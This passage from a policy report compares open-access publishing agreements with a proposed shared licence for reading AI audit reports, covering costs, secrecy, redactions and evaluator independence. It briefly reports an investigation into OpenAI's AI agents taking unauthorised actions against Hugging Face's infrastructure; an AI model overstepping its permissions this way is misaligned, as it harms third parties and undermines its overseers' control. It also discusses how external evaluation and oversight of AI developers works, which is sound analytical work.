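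Wu, Ning and Wang's *The Open Access Paradox* comes closest to isolating the effect of the agreements. American universities started their agreements at different times, so the paper compares universities that had one with those that did not yet. It estimates that agreements raised hybrid open access by around 26 percentage points. Plan S rules probably explain little of this increase, since most of the funders behind them are European. But the timing of the agreements wasn't random, and a university may sign just as its researchers are becoming keener on open access.

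The gain for readers was smaller than 26 points, because authors also posted fewer free manuscripts in repositories. Wu and his coauthors found that paying for open access increased citations by 14% on average, but by much less once they accounted for free copies elsewhere. Many of the people who wanted these articles evidently had another way to get them. Outside researchers have no other way to get an unpublished audit report, so opening one to them might matter more than opening an article.

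European evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Understanding differences of the OA uptake within the German university landscape (2010-2020)* (2022) compares German universities and finds that their mix of subjects explains most of the variation in open access. By 2020, the share of a university's articles covered by agreements also explained a considerable part of the variation in hybrid publishing. *Choices of immediate open access and the relationship to journal ranking* (Wenaas, 2022) examines 186,621 articles from Norway, published from 2013 to 2021, and finds that hybrid publishing surged after agreements began in 2019. But the analysis is descriptive, and Norway had also endorsed Plan S.

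Cancelled agreements may provide a better test. The University of Fribourg's *Springer Nature and SAGE* (2026) records that Switzerland has had no agreement with either publisher since 1 January 2026. MF's *Open Access-agreements*, written for staff at that Norwegian institution, notes that Norway's negotiators failed to agree with Wiley in February 2025. If Swiss authors' open share falls at Springer Nature but holds steady at publishers that still have agreements, the agreements were probably raising that share. Authors could also respond by moving to other publishers, so a good study would have to track where they publish.

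### No fee for the author, and a rule from the funder

Strong evidence shows that authors publish openly far more often when they don't have to pay. For years, few authors chose the open access option in hybrid journals. Springer reported in 2009 that 1% of the articles in its hybrid journals were open, and the figure across publishers was about 4% between 2011 and 2013. After some European countries set up central funds for APCs, their universities published a larger share of their articles as hybrid open access than others did. The share reached 17% at British universities in 2014–2017, compared with a median of 7.1% across the universities studied. Wenaas cites a survey of 2,112 people at North American universities, more than half of whom were unwilling to pay any fee. The American estimate of 26 points is consistent with this evidence.

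Restrictions in an agreement seem to reduce the share of articles made open access through it. Lib4RI's *Open Access Agreements* compares publishers used by four Swiss research institutes. That share was lower at Springer Nature and the American Chemical Society, whose agreements had national quotas and other exclusions, than at publishers without such limits. Some of the difference is automatic, since an excluded article can't be made open access under the agreement. The comparison also leaves out articles made open access by other routes.

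It is less certain whether sparing authors the paperwork matters in itself, because the agreements removed the fee and the invoice together, and some also made open publication the default. *The Impact of Transformative Agreements on Reading and Publishing Behavior* (2025) reports a survey in which authors with funding became readier to pick the hybrid option if it had not occurred to them earlier. This suggests that simply presenting authors with the option helps, but the survey covered a single library's agreement with one publisher.

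This lesson transfers poorly to AI audits, because removing the fee works on authors who are already glad to have more readers.

Funder requirements for openness plausibly raised uptake, but the evidence is only moderate. The timing fits Plan S, and open publishing grew most in northern and western Europe, where Plan S funders are strong. But the same countries signed the most agreements in the same years, and none of these studies separates the effect of the requirements from that of the agreements. China expressed support for Plan S in 2018, yet Chinese authors have published little open access work in hybrid journals. Jahn notes that they have only limited research funding for open access fees. Requirements seem to raise uptake only if there is money for the fees, or at least a funder that can refuse the next grant.

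The registry of agreements grew from about 1,300 entries in April 2025 to 1,644 a year later, after cOAlition S had ended its financial support, although some of the new entries are renewals. An AI developer does not answer to a research funder in this way. The nearest equivalent would be a government or large customer that made access to audit reports a condition of something the developer wanted, such as permission to sell a model or a contract to supply one.

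## What the agreements did to cost and fragmentation

British universities paid publishers £137 million in 2022 for the transitional agreements that Jisc had negotiated. The agreements seem to have held down what the universities pay, but library staff must spend time running them, and they saved staff less work than Jisc had hoped. They did nothing for the many authors they don't cover, who must pay separately or go without.

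The fullest evidence on these three costs comes from *A review of transitional agreements in the UK* (Brayman, Devenney and colleagues, 2024), which covers Jisc's contracts with 38 publishers. The main authors work for Jisc, which negotiated the contracts, but they are fairly critical of the results. The review judges the agreements by requirements that British universities first set in 2018: an agreement should reduce costs, let authors comply with their funders' rules, make prices and plans transparent, make open articles easy to find, and reduce the work for authors and administrators.

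The agreements' clearest success was compliance with funders' open access policies. In December 2023, 93% of articles funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, met its policy, and 63% of those did so through a Jisc agreement. Only 12 of the 38 publishers let authors meet such policies by posting a free manuscript instead. At the other 26, the only alternative to an agreement was paying an article processing charge (APC).

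### Money paid to publishers

The simplest way to estimate savings is to compare an agreement's first-year fee with what the same institutions spent on that publisher's subscriptions and APCs the year before. By this measure, Brayman and colleagues found that spending with 37 publishers fell by £16.7 million, from about £122 million. Elsevier accounted for £11.9 million of the fall. Twenty agreements cost less than the old arrangements and 17 cost more, but the increases totalled only about £1.2 million. The review gives a saving of 29% for agreements that began in 2022, but this is a share of the new, lower fee. As a share of the old spending, it is 23%. The comparison excludes Springer Nature because its agreements began too early.

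Brayman and colleagues also modelled what universities would have paid in 2022 without the agreements, which a first-year comparison can't show. They estimated that subscriptions for reading alone would have cost £110 million. At list price, APCs for the articles that authors without grants published under the agreements would have added £66 million. They assumed that universities would have paid for half of these articles and that authors would have posted free manuscripts of the rest, which brings the total to £143 million. The agreements cost the same universities £101 million, a saving of £42 million.

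That result depends heavily on the assumption that universities would otherwise have paid APCs for half of the articles. Half looks high, given how few authors paid for open access in hybrid journals before the agreements. If universities had paid for only a quarter, the saving would fall to about £25 million, and if they had paid for none, to £9 million. Even the £9 million depends on Jisc's estimate of what publishers would have charged for subscriptions.

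The savings also vary considerably by publisher. The table's last column shows what the open articles would have cost at list-price APCs, as a share of the agreement's fee.

| Publisher | Modelled cost of agreement, 2022 | Modelled cost without it | Saving | APC value of articles as share of fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | £32.9m | £55.2m | £22.3m | 77% |
| Wiley | £21.2m | £25.1m | £3.9m | 61% |
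| Taylor & Francis | £16.3m | £24.2m | £7.9m | 118% |
| Sage | £9.5m | £12.7m | £3.2m | 79% |
| Oxford University Press | £4.9m | £6.4m | £1.6m | 158% |
| Royal Society of Chemistry | £1.95m | £1.74m | −£0.21m | 122% |
| Royal Society | £0.61m | £0.46m | −£0.15m | 85% |
| Karger | £0.27m | £0.21m | −£0.05m | 21% |

Elsevier, Wiley, Taylor & Francis and Sage account for £37 million of the £42 million. Eleven publishers, mostly societies and small presses, cost more under an agreement than without one. The figure is seven in the review's text, and the appendix lists Taylor & Francis as excluded from this calculation, so the breakdown is somewhat uncertain. Universities accepted some of these increases deliberately. One institution paid the Royal Society £8,000 more than before and got ten more journals and unlimited open publishing. Brayman and colleagues suggest that savings on the large publishers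 may have helped universities support the small ones.

The APC value of the articles rose from 73% of the agreements' cost in 2020 to 88% in 2022, which the review treats as progress towards paying for publishing instead of reading. This is weak evidence, because a publisher could raise the percentage by raising its list prices. The average hybrid APC did rise, from $2,867 in 2016–2017 to $3,336 in 2022–2023.

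These figures exclude value added tax. The UK taxes publishing services but not fees for reading digital content, so moving money from reading to publishing created a tax bill, which Jisc estimates at over £8 million for a period of less than a year. Universities also paid up to £9.4 million of the agreements' cost in 2022 from UKRI grants, so some of the cost had moved from library budgets to a research funder.

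Universities had accepted the agreements as a temporary expense on the way to full open access. But about two-thirds of the publishers converted no journals at all between 2018 and 2022, and at the conversion rate of that period, the five largest would need at least 70 years to convert the journals in their Jisc agreements. About 40% of British authors' articles in the covered journals stayed behind a paywall throughout. Many of the newly open articles would previously have been free as manuscripts in repositories. Brayman and colleagues concluded that the agreements, in their current form, would not achieve full open access in an acceptable time.

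Research from other countries supports that conclusion but provides less evidence about cost. Riegelman and Langham-Putrow found 151 studies of transformative agreements, 80 of them case studies. The studies differed so much in period, publisher and method that combining their results was difficult. The review still concluded that agreements increase open access in hybrid journals, that consortia can be important in managing them, and that the publishing system as a whole has not been transformed. *Goals and evaluations of transformative agreements* (Ward, 2026) examined the websites and reports of 18 consortia. Most had a stated goal and had assessed their agreements, though in very different depth. Cost-neutrality was a common goal. A consortium that wants only to avoid paying more could count an agreement as a success without saving anything, so Jisc's savings may not be typical.

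A March 2026 post on ACRLog, a blog for academic librarians, argues that agreements with the large publishers are still Big Deals with the same faults. According to the post, the Max Planck librarians who proposed the idea expected later contracts to drop lump sums and capped allowances, and to charge after publication for the articles actually published. The post says negotiators have lost sight of that aim with the big publishers.

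### Prices that libraries could not disclose

For a long time, libraries could not easily find out whether they were getting a good price. Large commercial publishers insisted on clauses that forbade libraries to disclose what they had paid for a Big Deal, according to LSE (2014). Bergstrom, Courant and McAfee (2014), in *Evaluating big deal journal bundles*, used public-records laws to get around these clauses and request the contracts from American universities. Elsevier sued in Washington state, claiming that its prices were trade secrets, and contested another request in Texas. The authorities in both states rejected its objections, according to The Taper's *Weekend Big Deal Longread for Friday, Sept. 13, 2019*.

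The contracts showed that institutions paid drastically different prices for the same kind of bundle. *Researchers find some universities are getting poor value* (2014), a news report on the study, describes two universities with similar numbers of staff and PhD students, one of which paid considerably more than the other. The researchers looked for other characteristics that might explain such gaps and found none. They suspected that the price depended on the individual librarian's knowledge and negotiating skill. A consortium should help most with this problem, since it gives a small college the same negotiator as a large university.

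Researchers elsewhere ran into the same secrecy. *Journal subscription expenditure of UK higher education institutions* used freedom-of-information requests because, it explains, the law overrides nondisclosure clauses. For *The political economy of academic publishing*, researchers asked the Austrian library consortium several times for actual costs but got no further information.

Contract terms are more public now. Jisc publishes its agreements in the main public registry, run by the ESAC initiative, and Projekt DEAL published its contract with Wiley. But a published price doesn't show a library what the publisher's work costs. cOAlition S set up a price comparison service to address this, but by July 2023 only nine of Jisc's 38 publishers had submitted data to it. None of the three universities that Brayman and colleagues studied closely had registered to use it. University College London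 (UCL) said its staff were not accountants and found simpler explanations from publishers more useful.

Researchers could expose these prices only because the buyers were public universities, which are subject to records requests. Anthropic and METR are both private organisations, so an outside researcher could not use such a request to see the terms of an audit contract between them. A bundled access agreement would have to require publication of its price and terms from the start, because outsiders might have no way to obtain them later.

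### One contract for the author, dozens for the library

An author deals with an agreement only when a paper is accepted, usually through a single form, while the library has to administer every agreement it has joined. Suppose a country has 100 universities that all want agreements with 40 publishers. If each university negotiates alone, they need 4,000 contracts. A consortium reduces this to 40, but each university still has to apply 40 sets of rules to its own authors, so there are still 4,000 working relationships.

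UCL had 39 agreements in 2023. Its head of open access services told Brayman and colleagues that approving an article is fairly quick but takes more skill than paying an APC invoice did. Staff have to interpret different article types, funder policies, publishers' systems and rules about authors with two employers. They sometimes have to ask the author for the manuscript because the publisher supplies too little information. UCL moved the work to higher-grade staff, appointed a manager to deal with new workflows and problems, and keeps many template messages to explain to authors what they are eligible for. UCL also said it could not have made so many papers open without the agreements.

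The agreements may save smaller universities time. Edge Hill University used to handle APC requests one by one and now receives fewer of them. But its staff noted that Taylor & Francis's system required an author to supply the amount and reference number of an APC quote even when no APC was due. Lancaster University said the time saved depended on each publisher's criteria and systems. The estimates of money saved do not include this staff time.

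Some of the variation is in the contracts themselves. Of the 13 German agreements that Dörner compared, 12 required the publisher to send article records to Crossref, but only four specified which details to include. Two contracts referred to a standard identifier for institutions, but the publishers' records under them contained none. Without such identifiers, anyone matching articles to universities has to compare names, which is slow and error-prone.

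The ESAC registry listed 1,644 agreements in April 2026, 177 of them with German institutions and consortia. Fewer were in force at that time, because the registry keeps old contracts and lists each renewal separately. Six of Dörner's 13 agreements had already ended by then. But each new entry can bring its own list of journals, eligible authors and permitted licences.

Spending has meanwhile stayed concentrated among a few publishers. Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, Taylor & Francis and Sage received £112.3 million of the £137 million that British universities spent through Jisc in 2022. Publishing still has a great many contracts, whereas AI has few frontier developers, so a bundled access agreement would start with fewer contracts to manage. But if each developer set its own rules on who counts as a researcher and how to apply, universities would face a small version of UCL's problem.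 Common rules would prevent this, even without a single contract.

### Authors and publishers left out

Many British researchers cannot use Jisc's agreements. The review's data include 81,838 articles from 2022 with a British corresponding author. Authors at institutions eligible to join the agreements wrote 74% of these articles, and authors at institutions that had joined the relevant agreement wrote 65%. Only 47% of the articles were published under an agreement.

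The other quarter came from independent researchers and from authors whose employers, such as hospitals and companies, were not Jisc members. Brayman and colleagues estimate that more than 11,000 such organisations published in journals covered by an active agreement they could not join, but warn that this is probably an overcount. Most published only a few articles each, but Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, published 1,281 in five years. Jisc and the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds medical research, are testing whether they can affordably extend open publishing to all researchers.

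Publishers offer some relief to authors in poorer countries, few of whom are covered by an agreement. Of the 38 publishers Jisc surveyed, 21 replied, and 20 of those had or were planning fee waivers for authors who could not pay.

The evidence on small publishers is mixed. Jisc signed agreements with many of them, including societies with only a few journals, and some did better than the large publishers at making British authors' articles open. But universities that have committed most of their money to five companies have little left for anyone else. Universities in Jisc's case studies also worried that the emphasis on sophisticated automated systems could exclude publishers that can't afford them. The ten largest publishers published just over 90% of the open British articles in hybrid journals and 78% of the closed ones. Brayman and colleagues could not tell whether the agreements had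 contributed to this concentration.

People outside these agreements still benefit as readers. A hospital doctor who can't publish under the Wiley agreement can read the papers that university authors publish openly under it. If a licence let member institutions read confidential audit reports, however, an independent researcher or a journalist would get nothing from it unless the contract named them as eligible. Exclusion would therefore be a more serious fault in a bundled access agreement than it is in publishing.

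### A publisher that became fully open

The best argument for the agreements is that some publishers have used them to stop selling subscriptions to their research. The most prominent recent case is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals. ACM told its community that all publications in its digital library would be open access from January 2026. Its president, Yannis Ioannidis, said in OpenAIRE's *Opening Computing Research to the World* (2026) that the society's council had decided in 2020 to make the change within five years.

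ACM pays for this through ACM Open. An institution pays a flat annual fee, and its authors can publish as much as they like without an APC. According to ACM, the fee depends on how many articles the institution published on average over the previous three years and stays fixed for the length of the contract. Institutions therefore know their costs in advance, unlike under the German contracts, which charge per article. ACM still sells a premium version of its library, with bulk downloads, better search tools and an index of other publishers' work.

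In *ACM's Transition to Open Access*, Delman told the organisers of ACM's 2026 conferences that more than 2,600 institutions had joined, covering about 76% of conference papers. By January, Ioannidis put the number at over 3,000. For the remaining papers, authors must pay an APC unless they get a waiver, and Delman warned that waivers are rare. ACM has subsidised the charge for 2026, cutting it from the normal $700 to $250 for members and from $1,000 to $350 for others.

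Universities that publish a lot pay more under this system. The first British agreement with ACM raised spending by 113%, though from a very low base, and a later version significantly raised costs for about a third of British subscribers. UCL called joining a difficult decision, but was reassured that ACM was willing to publish its income and expenses, which large commercial publishers have generally not done.

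Small colleges may find it cheaper to pay per paper. Computing in the Liberal Arts' *ACM Open Discussion* lists the price for a college with up to three papers a year as $6,000, or what it already spends on reading if that is less. Three conference papers by non-members would cost $1,050 in 2026, or $3,000 at the normal price. Since the articles are now free to read, a college that had been paying several thousand dollars has good reason to leave and let its authors cover the fees. If many colleges left, ACM would have to recover the lost income from other institutions or from authors.

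Agreements can pay for a full transition to open access when the publisher has decided to make one, as ACM had. Elsevier and Wiley signed similar contracts without deciding on a full transition. A bundled access agreement for audit reports would likewise depend on developers already wanting to share them.

### The agreements for 2026 to 2028

Research funders as a group have become less willing to support transformative agreements. cOAlition S stopped its joint funding at the end of 2024, although Brayman and colleagues note that individual members can make their own decisions. In 2023 the EU recommended that member states invest in not-for-profit publishing systems. In its review, Jisc advised British universities to move money from poorly performing agreements to alternatives.

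Universities negotiated new agreements with lower prices as a main aim. Jisc negotiated with the five largest publishers at the same time, so that each had to compete with the others' offers. Times Higher Education's *UK publishing deals with ‘big five’ hailed as ‘key milestone’* (2025) reports that universities had rejected earlier proposals over price. The last of the five negotiations concluded in December 2025. Jisc's *Landmark publishing agreements for UK universities* describes savings compared with historic pricing but gives no figure. The agreements include a trial in which certain journals will drop per-article fees and become fully open once they meet set thresholds. This could address the complaint that payments rise with output, though the announcement doesn't specify the thresholds.

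Jisc acknowledged that some universities would not be able to afford the offers. By 6 February 2026, eight had confirmed they would not take up the Elsevier agreement, including Sheffield, York and Lancaster, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Silent decoupling’ under way as Elsevier talks near crunch point* (2026). Swansea also declined Springer Nature's. Sheffield joined the other four publishers' agreements, so it was not objecting to the model in general. Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh accepted Elsevier's offer, and the company said the vast majority of institutions were taking part.

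David Prosser, director of Research Libraries UK, expected the number of institutions leaving Elsevier to reach well into double figures, mostly without announcements. He thought money was often only part of the reason and that some academics and librarians were fed up with the slow progress towards open access. A librarian familiar with the talks said teaching-focused universities were also reconsidering, because some felt they were subsidising universities that publish far more. This complaint is hard to avoid when one price covers institutions with very different needs. A shared licence for audit reports would probably attract it too, since only a few universities have many researchers who would read them.

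Elsevier says it is working individually with the universities that declined, outside the national framework. Those universities may get terms that suit them better, but they will have to negotiate alone, as they did before the consortium existed.

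## What keeps audit reports from outside researchers

A bundled agreement would make access to audit reports easier to negotiate, but negotiation is a small part of what keeps researchers from reading them. Many evaluations produce no usable report, and developers often decide how much of the evidence an evaluator can publish. The first premise in the case for a bundled agreement is therefore mostly false. The table lists six possible barriers and what such an agreement could do about each.

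| Barrier | Example | What a bundled agreement could do |
|---|---|---|
| No report exists | An evaluator's advice goes straight into the developer's internal assessment | Nothing |
| The report is too thin | A system card gives the evaluator's work one paragraph | Very little, since more people would read the same paragraph |
| The contents are confidential | The full report describes weaknesses in a model's safeguards | Something, if the developer would show the report to vetted readers |
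| The developer controls publication | The evaluator's contract lets the developer redact or approve the report | Nothing, since readers are not party to that contract |
| Readers must negotiate access | Each university asks each developer separately | Remove most of the work |
| Access costs money | Someone has to vet readers and prepare a version for them | Spread the cost |

### Missing, thin and outdated reports

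Most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Evaluators who work this way can usually publish freely, but public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a developer's tests, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. The reports that would justify a special agreement are those by evaluators who have seen non-public information, and there are still few such reports.

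More audit reports should appear soon. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the company's evaluators, and mentions early discussions with several others. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training. A pledge to work with evaluators does not guarantee that each one will publish a report, though Anthropic said that METR would publish its results.

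A university could not expect audit reports to explain their methods the way journal articles do, given how little detail system cards often include about outside evaluations. A bundled agreement would buy access only to the documents that exist, so the evaluator's contract or the law would have to require fuller reports.

Audit reports also go out of date much faster than journal articles. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's August report and appeared on 5 November, but its main conclusion was about the company's models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier.

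An old audit report is still useful for studying how evaluators reach their conclusions, but much less useful for judging whether a current model is safe. If universities had to join a licence and get each reader approved before anyone could open a report, some findings would be out of date before researchers could read them.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of an audit report private. Anthropic says that some of the information would be useful to malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. For example, a report on a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons might describe the prompts that got past them. Publishing those prompts would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop, and a researcher could follow most of the evaluator's argument without seeing the prompts.

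Brundage and colleagues accept much of this, although they want far more outside scrutiny than developers face now. They think many details should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes expert judgement. They point to other industries, where independent auditors examine private information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. They would reserve the full report for boards, executives and some regulators, so outside researchers would have no more access than the general public.

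This arrangement works well when readers can trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence. AI evaluation does not yet warrant that trust. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Even people who see all the evidence can struggle to interpret it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Other qualified readers might interpret this evidence differently, but they cannot see it.

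Repeatable tests would reduce the need for trust, because outsiders could rerun them and compare the results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But an outsider can't repeat an analysis of a company's internal records without those records.

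The information that developers most want to protect can also be what readers most need. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past evaluations said that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk, and that this can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, if AI tools have made a developer's researchers much faster, rivals would like to know how. The public would also want to know about the speedup, because the company's models may be improving faster than anyone can test them.

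*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote about the speed-up from AI in the public and private versions of its August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up, but by a factor of less than 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

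The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was, both of which matter for judging the risk. In its review of the same report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A figure like 1.97 would do little to help a rival build a better model, but a description of the tools and training methods behind it might help a great deal. A careful redaction would remove the methods and leave the figure. Outside readers usually can't tell whether a redaction has done this, so they depend on an evaluator who has seen both the full and redacted versions.

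A bundled agreement could help by letting researchers who sign a nondisclosure agreement read a fuller version of the report than the public sees. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. But those arrangements usually involve few people, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 1% with 10 readers and about 39% with 500. A developer would probably remove the most dangerous passages before sharing a report that widely, which would be sensible but would leave researchers with another redacted version.

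Researchers might also find it hard to use what they read. Copyright protects only the wording of a journal article, so readers can discuss its findings in print, but a nondisclosure agreement restricts the information itself. A researcher who found a mistake in the confidential evidence might need the developer's permission to explain it, and would then have the same problem as the evaluator.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

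In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their most important findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for them. On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

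The companies feared that embedded evaluators, who work inside the company they are evaluating, could take proprietary information to rivals. According to one of the sources, the measures under discussion included having company employees observe embedded teams at work and preventing evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect trade secrets, but it would also make it harder for the same people to compare developers at first hand. Such comparisons are part of what researchers would want from a collection of reports on several companies.

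*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. New evaluators are still getting to know its models, so for now Anthropic reviews and must approve their reports. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve entire reports. It removes confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers about any large cuts.

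In these replies, Anthropic acknowledged that it approves some reports and OpenAI acknowledged that it removes material, but the claim that both companies wanted strict control depends on anonymous sources. Anthropic's explanation is partly convincing, since a new evaluator is more likely to misunderstand an unfamiliar system, but a right to comment would be enough to deal with misunderstandings. Brundage and colleagues recommend something close to this, a structured opportunity for companies to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions. A right of approval also lets a company block an accurate report.

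Published accounts also disagree about the contract terms that Reuters saw. Stan writes that under one contract already in use, labs let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports the opposite, that certain contracts prevent evaluators from disclosing confidential information without the company's authorisation. The second version fits better with OpenAI's statement that it usually removes such details. But guesswork can't settle such a basic contradiction, so the contract is poor evidence for either side.

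An investigation published in August shows how OpenAI's approach can work. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations, examined how OpenAI's AI agents took unauthorised actions against Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Radar Digital, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions. They praised the level of access. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented. They said the report omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they identified.

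Unlike a marked redaction, a change in a report's emphasis between drafts is invisible to readers, so they can't allow for it. Some of OpenAI's comments may well have made the report clearer, but readers would need the earlier draft to judge.

### What METR could publish in November

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. On paper, these terms are better for readers than those for the February Risk Report, when Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review.

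METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research on 5 November. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. The assessment included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

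Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This reason is partly commercial. It is also a safety argument for people who think AI is advancing too fast, and in September Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Either motive would justify the same cuts, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

Anthropic kept its promise in one sense, because METR published its main conclusions. But without most of the evidence behind them, other researchers can't check whether METR gave too much weight to one indicator or whether another explanation fits the same data.

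METR's review of the February report had weaker terms but appeared without redactions. The deeper access in October probably explains some of the difference, because an evaluator who sees more confidential evidence tends to rely on it more, and redactions then remove more of the argument. If so, better access could make evaluators' conclusions more reliable but leave outside readers with less of the reasoning. These are only two cases, with different questions but the same evaluator and developer.

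This dispute was not about who could read the finished reports. METR's November reports are free on its website, so a licence would add nothing unless it covered the redacted passages. A consortium of universities could ask for those, but Anthropic removed them to keep them from other developers. A university licence would give access to students and staff who may later work for those developers. Such moves are common, and a contract covering several hundred institutions could hardly forbid them.

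### Reports that governments withhold

Government evaluators can also keep their findings private. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main AI testing unit, evaluates frontier models before release and has published information about their capabilities. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI would apparently continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

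The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This concern is a serious reason to withhold dangerous details, but a pause on public reports is much broader because it also withholds findings that would help nobody build a weapon.

The executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. The government might then learn more about new models and the public less. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Only participating companies would receive the details, so researchers and American allies would have to guess how the evaluations would work.

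Public-records requests exposed the prices of journal bundles but have been less successful with AI testing. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for information about the Trump administration's AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework is not an audit report, but researchers would need to know its methods to interpret any findings that became public.

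A bundled agreement with developers would not cover CAISI's reports, because the government could still keep its own findings private even if every frontier developer signed. Government evaluators would have to join the agreement as separate parties, and they might refuse for security reasons that universities could not easily challenge.

### Negotiation, cost and the developer's incentives

Of the barriers to access, a bundled agreement would do most to reduce negotiation. But developers now negotiate one-off contracts with evaluators rather than readers, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work.

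Universities had been paying for subscriptions and APCs for years before consortia combined the two. No comparable contracts appear to exist for reading audit reports, so a joint contract would save work only after developers had agreed to admit outside readers.

Price is also a minor barrier for readers, because the reports evaluators publish are generally free. Money matters more earlier, when someone has to pay for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

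A publisher can profit from wider access if someone pays for it, but a developer may lose by it. An interviewee in Tech Brew (2025) argued that secrecy gives AI companies a large competitive advantage, because competitors can use anything a company reveals.

A subscription fee would not change this. Suppose that 500 researchers each paid $1,000 a year to read a developer's audit reports. If a leaked training method would cost the developer $100 million in lost advantage, a 0.5% chance of a leak would cancel out the entire $500,000 in fees. The true figures could be very different, but selling access would look attractive only if the fee were enormous or the reports almost harmless.

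Developers do benefit from openness. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, and an outside evaluator's agreement gives people more reason to believe that a model's risks are low. Most of that benefit comes from publishing the conclusion. Publishing the detailed evidence adds some credibility but creates most of the commercial risk, so a developer has a reason to publish the conclusion and redact the evidence, much as Anthropic did in November. Regulators or large customers could change this by refusing to accept conclusions without the evidence. Universities could also refuse, but developers depend on them much less.

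Negotiating once for many parties may be more useful in the contracts between developers and evaluators. METR has the right to disclose redactions and is protected from a veto, whereas a new evaluator may have to let Anthropic approve its report. If one negotiation secured METR's terms for every evaluator, newcomers would not have to win them alone, and outside researchers would have more to read without signing anything.

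## Standard terms for audits, set by contract or by law

Developers and evaluators could agree on standard contract terms in advance, including a right for evaluators to publish their findings. Biologists have had a standard contract for sharing research materials since 1995, and their experience suggests that the contract saves little work when one side has a reason to insist on its own wording. Evaluators have written a standard of their own, but the early adopters they name are all evaluators, and a right to publish confidential findings needs the developer's consent. Existing laws don't replace such terms, because they mostly require developers to publish their own summaries.

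### One signature for many transfers

Biologists often need cell lines, genes or laboratory animals that another institution holds. That institution usually wants a contract, known as a material transfer agreement, before it sends anything. In March 1995 a notice in the Federal Register (1995) set out a standard agreement, the Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement (UBMTA), and proposed a way to avoid negotiating terms for each transfer.

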